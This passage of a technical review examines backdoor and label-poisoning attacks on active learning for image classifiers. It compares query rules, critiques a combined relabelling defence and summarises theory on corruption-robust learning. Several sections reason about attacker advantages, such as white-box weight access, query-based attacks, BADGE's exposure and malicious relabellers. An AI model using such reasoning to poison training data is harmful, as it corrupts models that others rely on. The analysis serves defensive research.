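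Zhi and colleagues' claim that the CL pattern is ineffective in active learning is accurate for SVHN but too strong for CIFAR-10, where entropy sampling raised the pattern's success from 11.5% to 33.8%. That was still only about half of the 66.6% it achieved with all the poison in the first batch, even though entropy sampling had selected almost three quarters of the poison. The changes that made the poisoned images rank highly may have weakened their effect on training.

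Attack success also varies widely across the ten target classes, which the averages don't show. With the SIG pattern on CIFAR-10 and 1% of the pool poisoned, success rates under the uncertainty rules were above 70% for some classes and below 50% for others. A defence that works for one target class may therefore not have been tested against the strongest version of the attack.

### What the attacker needs to know

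The attack depended on access to the model's weights. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the poison using a network with a different design or different random starting weights, uncertainty sampling selected about as much of it as random sampling did, and the backdoor succeeded about as often with either method. Standard techniques for making attacks transfer between models did not help. Two networks can be equally accurate and still be unsure about different images.

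Keeping the weights private would therefore have stopped this version of the attack from exploiting the query rule. This protection is weaker for a team that adapts a publicly released model, because an attacker could download the same weights the team would use to select the first batch, which matters most. The protection would be stronger if the team had trained the public model further on private data before selecting that batch.

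*Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) assumed an attacker with less access, who could not see the weights but could send images to the target model and see either its confidence in each class or only its chosen class. Both versions of the attack succeeded against several image classifiers. When the attacker saw only the chosen class, backdoor success averaged 68% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN. The target model used margin sampling, which is another reason not to treat that rule as safe. These results are consistent with the failed transfer attacks, because this attacker could learn about the target model from its answers. However, preparing the attack took up to about 520,000 queries, which the model's operator could limit or notice.

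### One query rule in the Delft thesis

*Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested many more combinations of dataset, network and pattern. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of 43 kinds of traffic sign. But every experiment used the least-confidence query rule, with no comparison to random queries or to a batch rule designed to avoid overlap, so the thesis cannot show whether either would have reduced the risk.

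The thesis compares three ways for the attacker to choose which images to poison after least confidence has already selected the batch. They are called "uncertainty", "certainty" and "random", which makes them easy to mistake for query rules. Poisoning the images the model was most sure about worked best, and poisoning those it was least sure about worked worst. Mendez suggests that the model learns the backdoor more firmly from images it already classifies with confidence.

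Mendez achieved success rates above 95% on MNIST with only 1% of the data poisoned, and clean accuracy barely changed. CIFAR-10 and ResNet were more resistant. In these experiments, the attacker could alter images after the query, and usually their labels too. The attacker therefore needs access to the queried data before training, which an outside labelling company might have, but doesn't need any influence over the query rule.

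In another experiment, Mendez compared poisoning the pool before the query with poisoning the batch afterwards. Poisoning the pool made the success rate lower and less stable. On MNIST with one pattern, the rate varied between about 60% and 100%, whereas poisoning the batch kept it near 100%.

If 1% of the pool is poisoned, a random batch of 1,500 images contains about 15 poisoned ones, the same number as when the attacker poisons 1% of the batch directly. If least confidence had strongly favoured poisoned images, poisoning the pool should have put more than 15 of them in each early batch and probably worked better than poisoning the batch. The result suggests that the rule did not favour these images, which the attacker had not tuned to rank highly. This is an inference, because Mendez measured backdoor success and not the number of poisoned images selected.

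### Batch rules remain almost untested

Zhi and colleagues left diversity-based and hybrid rules to future work but expected these might be vulnerable too. *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026) proposes a new hybrid rule and warns that active learning may be vulnerable to poisoning, but leaves protection against it to future work. There seems to be no published test of core-set selection or BADGE against a backdoor planted in an unlabelled pool.

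Zhao and Wressnegger's test of greedy k-center selection comes closest, but it used data that already had labels. They argue that covering the whole dataset makes a rule more likely to select poisoned images, because those images are part of the dataset. The uncertainty rules did better on average, but the subset chosen by the same rule could be nearly clean after one pass through the training data and heavily poisoned after another.

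Adding up each image's entropy over many passes made the selection much more stable. Zhao and Wressnegger built a defence on this idea, with extra training steps to separate clean images from poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, it kept about 55% of the training images, and at most 0.54% of those were poisoned. Across eight attacks, backdoor success averaged 1.8%. The method needs labels and repeated training, so it can't be used to choose which images to label. It might help clean the labelled set afterwards, but they did not test it on the small, uneven sets that active learning produces.

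Core-set selection might pick Zhi and colleagues' poisoned images about as often as random sampling would, because the attacker tuned them for uncertainty, not distance. It would pick more of them if the pattern also moved them far from ordinary images in the network's feature space, as with the corrupted images in *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, and fewer if the pattern grouped them closely together.

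BADGE is probably more exposed, because its embeddings are longer for images with uncertain predictions. Suppose all images have equally long feature vectors. The squared length of the embedding is then about 80 times larger for a prediction spread evenly over ten classes than for one with 90% confidence. If 50 poisoned images had such even predictions and the other 9,950 images had 90% confidence, the poisoned images would make up 0.5% of the pool but 29% of the total squared length, and that share strongly influences BADGE's first picks. The share would be lower in a pool of degraded images, where predictions for many clean images are uncertain too. An attacker could also start from varied pictures of the target class so that BADGE doesn't skip them as near-copies.

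## A combined defence tested on two image classes

Lin and colleagues claim in one sentence of their conclusion that single-query rules can fail on deep networks and that uncertainty rules can fail under poisoning. In the same sentence, they name core-set selection as a comparison they would still like to make. Their experiments tested a defence that combines a diversity-based query rule with checks on the people who supply the labels, and did not test either claim.

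### How the defence works

The learner starts with a random labelled set and a protected test set, a representative labelled sample that the attacker cannot see. Each round then works as follows:

1. Group the pool into clusters. In each cluster, query the images whose features lie farthest from any labelled image.
2. Collect the labels and add altered copies of the labelled images to the training set. Some copies carry random noise. Others are adversarial examples, images changed just enough to make the network misclassify them. The copies need no new labels.
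3. Retrain the network and measure its accuracy on the protected test set.
4. If accuracy has dropped by more than a set threshold since the last round, have three other people relabel the new images, and discard any image on which they disagree.
5. If the three agree with one another but not with the original labeller, lower that labeller's trust score.

Step 1 resembles k-center selection within each cluster, but the formula, as Lin and colleagues write it, measures distance only to already labelled images and does not update after each pick. Step 1 could therefore send the annotators several near-copies from a remote part of a cluster.

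The check in steps 3 and 4 compares each model only with the one before it. If a malicious labeller contributes to every batch, including the first, accuracy may level off too low without dropping. A decline of half a point per round would also never exceed a one-point threshold.

### Airplanes and frogs

Lin and colleagues tested the defence on two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and frogs, with 3,000 training images, 2,000 test images and a classifier built on a 50-layer ResNet. Honest labellers made mistakes 5% of the time. With all 3,000 labels, the classifier reached 89% accuracy, so they counted how many labels each method needed to get there. They ran each method 30 times without an attack:

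| Labels needed for 89% accuracy | Random sampling | Combined defence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,186 | 572 |
| Standard deviation | 183 | 52 |
| Fewest | 608 | 462 |
| Most | 1,536 | 672 |

The difference between the means is about 18 times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it. The cause is unclear because Lin and colleagues never tested the components separately. They describe the baseline only as random selection and don't say whether it used the altered copies. The copies alone might account for much of the gain, since Munjal and colleagues raised random sampling's accuracy more by improving training than by doubling the labels. Lin and colleagues also don't say whether the 572 labels include those for the protected test set or any relabelling.

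They then made one of eleven labellers malicious by having that person label every airplane as a frog. Random sampling now scored between 44% and 52%, and stayed close to 50% even with all 3,000 images labelled. The combined defence still reached 89% with about 1,000 images labelled.

Once all 3,000 images have labels, every query rule has chosen the same ones, so random selection cannot explain the collapse. If the defence did prevent the collapse, it must have done so through the label checks or the extra training images.

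### One bad labeller in eleven

It is hard to see why this attack would reduce a two-class model to chance. If the classes are balanced and the labellers share the work equally, the malicious one flips 1/22 of all labels, or about 4.5%. Adding the honest labellers' mistakes, the share of airplanes labelled "frog" is

1/11 + (10/11 × 5%) ≈ 13.6%.

More than 86% of airplanes and about 95% of frogs still have the right label. A network that learned the most common label for each kind of image would classify both correctly.

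Misclassifying every airplane would not explain the lowest scores either. A model that called everything a frog would get 50% on a balanced test set. With 2,000 test images, 44% is more than five standard errors below chance, so the model was systematically misclassifying images at that point. Lin and colleagues do not explain this. They even cite earlier work in which one-sided mislabelling mostly hurt the targeted class and had little effect on the others. The code may have flipped many more labels than the description implies, or something may have gone wrong in training, but these are guesses.

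Other networks have stayed fairly accurate with similar or much noisier labels. *DeepShadows* (2020) trained a small convolutional network on 30,000 images to tell faint galaxies from image artefacts. Accuracy was 92.0% with the original labels, 91.4% with 5% of them flipped and 88.3% with 33% flipped. Flipping labels in only one direction gave similar results. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reported above 90% accuracy on MNIST after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one, though tolerating that much noise takes a larger dataset.

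The closest comparison uses cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on 7,000 images, 20% of which had random labels. In one version the randomly labelled images were also cats and dogs, so about 10% of all labels were wrong, close to the 9% in the airplane-and-frog experiment. The larger, deeper networks did best after they had fitted every random label, and they deteriorated little afterwards. The match is not exact, because these errors were random and there were more than twice as many images, but a fall to chance accuracy would still be surprising.

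### Are three labellers enough?

Lin and colleagues justify using three relabellers with a formula. If each person is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of h people is right is

1 − (1 − p)^h.

They take p = 93.91% from a study of how well people label CIFAR-10. Three people are then enough to exceed their target of 99.95%. But having one correct answer among three is of little use if nobody knows which one it is. The same assumptions give these figures:

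| Outcome with three labellers | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one is right | 99.98% |
| A majority is right | 98.9% |
| All three are right | 82.8% |

The defence discards an image after any disagreement, so the last row matters most. With two classes, it would discard about 17% of the images it rechecks even if everyone is honest. Only about one in 3,700 of the labels it keeps would be wrong. The discarded images would probably include many of the difficult ones, which may be the most useful for training.

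A malicious relabeller could exploit this. Suppose the three labellers are chosen at random from the same eleven people, one of them malicious, and the honest ones err 5% of the time. The malicious labeller would be in 3/11 of the groups and would cause a disagreement over almost every airplane those groups label. The check would keep about 62% of airplanes and 86% of frogs. The attacker could no longer insert many false labels but could still skew the training set towards frogs.

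It is also doubtful that labellers make their mistakes independently. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) had ten people label 3,000 news stories, with an average accuracy of 74%. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number of stories that all ten got wrong would be below 0.01, but the actual number was 89. One of these stories, about currency traders, was officially classed as "World", but nine people labelled it "Business". Three relabellers would probably agree on "Business" too, and the defence would then lower the trust score of anyone who had correctly answered "World".

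CIFAR-10N shows a similar problem for images. It contains CIFAR-10 labels from three independent workers, and *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) describes these labels as combined by majority vote. *Step-E* (2025) reports a single run in which an 18-layer ResNet reached 83.9% accuracy with the majority labels and 85.9% with the correct ones.

### A poisoning test that measured clean accuracy

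For the poisoning experiment, Lin and colleagues used feature collisions, in which a correctly labelled image has nearly the same features as a target image from the other class. The attacker wants the model to misclassify that one target. The researchers made poisoned images for many targets and kept only the attacks that fooled the baseline model, which left 67 poisoned images.

On the poisoned data, the combined defence reached similar test accuracy to random sampling with about half as many labels, the same saving as without an attack. This does not show that the defence protected the targets, since these attacks, like backdoors, need not lower clean accuracy. To show that it did, the paper would have needed to report how often the model misclassified the targets, or how many of the 67 images each method selected.

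The label checks would probably not help here, because the labels are correct and accuracy on the protected test set would not fall enough to trigger relabelling.

### What the experiments leave to citations

Lin and colleagues did not run uncertainty sampling or core-set selection, so their experiments don't support either half of the sentence in their conclusion. They cite no source there for the claim about single-query rules. Elsewhere they cite a paper by Ducoffe and Precioso that found these rules unreliable, but Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz suspected a programming error in that work.

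They support the claim about poisoning by reasoning that poisoned images usually lie near the decision boundary, where uncertainty-based selection picks images to label. They again cite Ducoffe and Precioso, along with a study of backdoors in image classifiers and one of clean-label poisoning that transfers between networks. Ducoffe and Precioso used adversarial examples to choose better queries, with no attacker involved. The experiments by Müller and Böttinger and by Zhi and colleagues are much better evidence for this claim, at least for attackers who know the network's weights.

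### What theory guarantees when labels are corrupt

In *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) prove what a learner can still achieve when an adversary corrupts labels. Examples arrive one at a time, and the learner decides immediately whether to request each label. Its goal is to find the best classifier in a finite list of two-class classifiers. Before each example arrives, the adversary may change the label probabilities of any possible example. The corruption in that round is the largest of these changes, and C is the total corruption over n rounds.

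Write R for the best classifier's error rate on honest labels. If the learner labels everything, picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes, and C is at most n/8, then with high probability its error exceeds R by at most

8RC/n + terms that shrink as n grows.

The malicious labeller in the airplane experiment raises the chance that an airplane is labelled "frog" from 5% to 13.6%, so C/n is about 0.086, below 1/8. If the best classifier disagrees with honest labels on 15% of images, the corruption term is about 10 percentage points, a substantial loss but far from a fall to chance. The theorem does not rule out such a fall, because its other terms grow with the number of classifiers and would be very large for a deep network with 3,000 labels.

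Active learning is more fragile. The classical algorithm, RobustCAL, keeps a list of classifiers that might still be the best and requests a label only when two of them disagree. From time to time it permanently drops those that have made too many more mistakes than the current leader. Chen and colleagues show how a small corruption can defeat it. Here is their counterexample with numbers filled in:

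| Type of example | Share of examples | Honest chance of label 1 | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 64% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare | 1% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Common | 35% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Classifier A is better, with an error of 32% against B's 33%. The adversary lowers the chance of label 1 for ambiguous examples from 50% to about 47%. A's apparent error rises to 34% and B's falls to 31%. After enough labels, RobustCAL drops A. With only B left, there can be no disagreement, so it never requests another label, even after the adversary stops. A learner that requests every label would eventually collect enough uncorrupted labels to choose A.

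Chen and colleagues fix this case by raising the threshold by half the share of examples on which a classifier and the current leader disagree. A and B disagree on 65% of examples, so the threshold rises by 32.5 points and A is easily kept despite trailing by three. The modified algorithm needs about as many labels as it would without corruption, provided that at every checkpoint the corruption so far is at most an eighth of the examples seen. A labeller who corrupts a steady 8.6% would meet that condition.

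An adversary who corrupts the first 1,000 labels in a stream of a million, only 0.1% of the total, can make the modified algorithm drop the best classifier at the start. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, CALruption, therefore never drops a classifier permanently. It requests labels with a probability that depends on how good the disagreeing classifiers currently appear, so later uncorrupted labels can restore one that looked bad. For a target excess error of ε, its error is within about ε + C/n of the best classifier's, up to a constant factor, and the number of extra labels it needs is roughly proportional to C.

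This protection requires more unlabelled examples. Its general error bound, which includes C/n, is weaker than the bound for labelling everything, which includes RC/n instead. The algorithm also has to compare all the classifiers on its list, which is impossible for a deep network. Chen and colleagues ran no experiments with it.

### Newer ways to handle wrong labels

Coverage methods such as core-set selection have a related weakness. They treat the area around a labelled image as covered even if the label is wrong, so they may not return there for a correct one. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) addresses this by filtering the labelled set between small batches. One filter trains several simple classifiers on pretrained features and flags a label if fewer than half of them agree with it. The query rule then ignores flagged images when calculating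 coverage, so it picks new images nearby.

On CIFAR-100 with half the labels replaced at random, this improved core-set selection, ProbCover and MaxHerding. Shafir and colleagues also ran a component test, which the airplane experiment lacks. They gave every method a perfect filter before training, and ProbCover still did better when it also used the filter to choose its queries, so the gain did not come only from cleaner training data. With real human labels, 40% of them wrong, the best version's advantage was small.

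Shafir and colleagues do not send suspect images back for relabelling, since the same annotator would probably repeat the mistake. Al Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, instead spend part of the label budget on relabelling. They found that margin-based active learning beat random sampling with clean labels but did worse than it with moderate label noise. Their method selects labelled examples that lie close to the decision boundary or conflict with their neighbours.

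The choice of examples matters because relabelling can also replace a correct label with a wrong one. If an annotator errs 30% of the time and each new label replaces the old one, 30% of the relabelled examples will be mislabelled afterwards. Relabelling therefore reduces errors only if more than 30% of the chosen examples were mislabelled before.

With 30% random errors, Al Forhad and Shi's method reached 95% on MNIST late in the run, compared with 88% for relabelling random examples. On CIFAR-10, the two methods reached 47% and 43%. They also tested consistent confusions, such as labelling a 7 as a 1, which are closer to what a malicious labeller would do. With these errors, after 50 rounds on MNIST, their method scored 84.9%, compared with 83.7% for ActiveLab, an older relabelling method, and 70.1% without relabelling. But asking the same person to relabel an example would not help if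 they gave the same wrong answer every time.

Real annotators add another problem for uncertainty sampling, because examples that confuse the model may also confuse people. In Totakura and colleagues' experiments, each query went to a randomly chosen person under the four standard rules. The table gives the share of queries that came back with the correct label, worked out from their averages:

| Query rule | News stories | Consumer complaints | Film plots |
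|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71% | 72% | 57% |
| Entropy | 66% | 67% | 50% |
| Core-set | 75% | 70% | 54% |
| BADGE | 71% | 73% | 57% |

Entropy sampling got the lowest share on all three datasets, although each gap could be partly noise because there were only three runs. Methods that had several people label the same text tended to do better than those that looked for a single best annotator. On film plots, the most successful method obtained only about four labelled texts per round, three of them correct, while random sampling obtained 20, of which 11 were correct.

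In *Reliable Active Learning from Unreliable Labels via Neural Collapse Geometry* (2025), Goel, Agarwal and colleagues report that a query rule based on the geometry of a network's features beat standard rules under synthetic label noise on CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) addresses deliberate attacks by training a support vector machine against an opponent that flips labels. This method makes training more robust but does not choose which examples to label.
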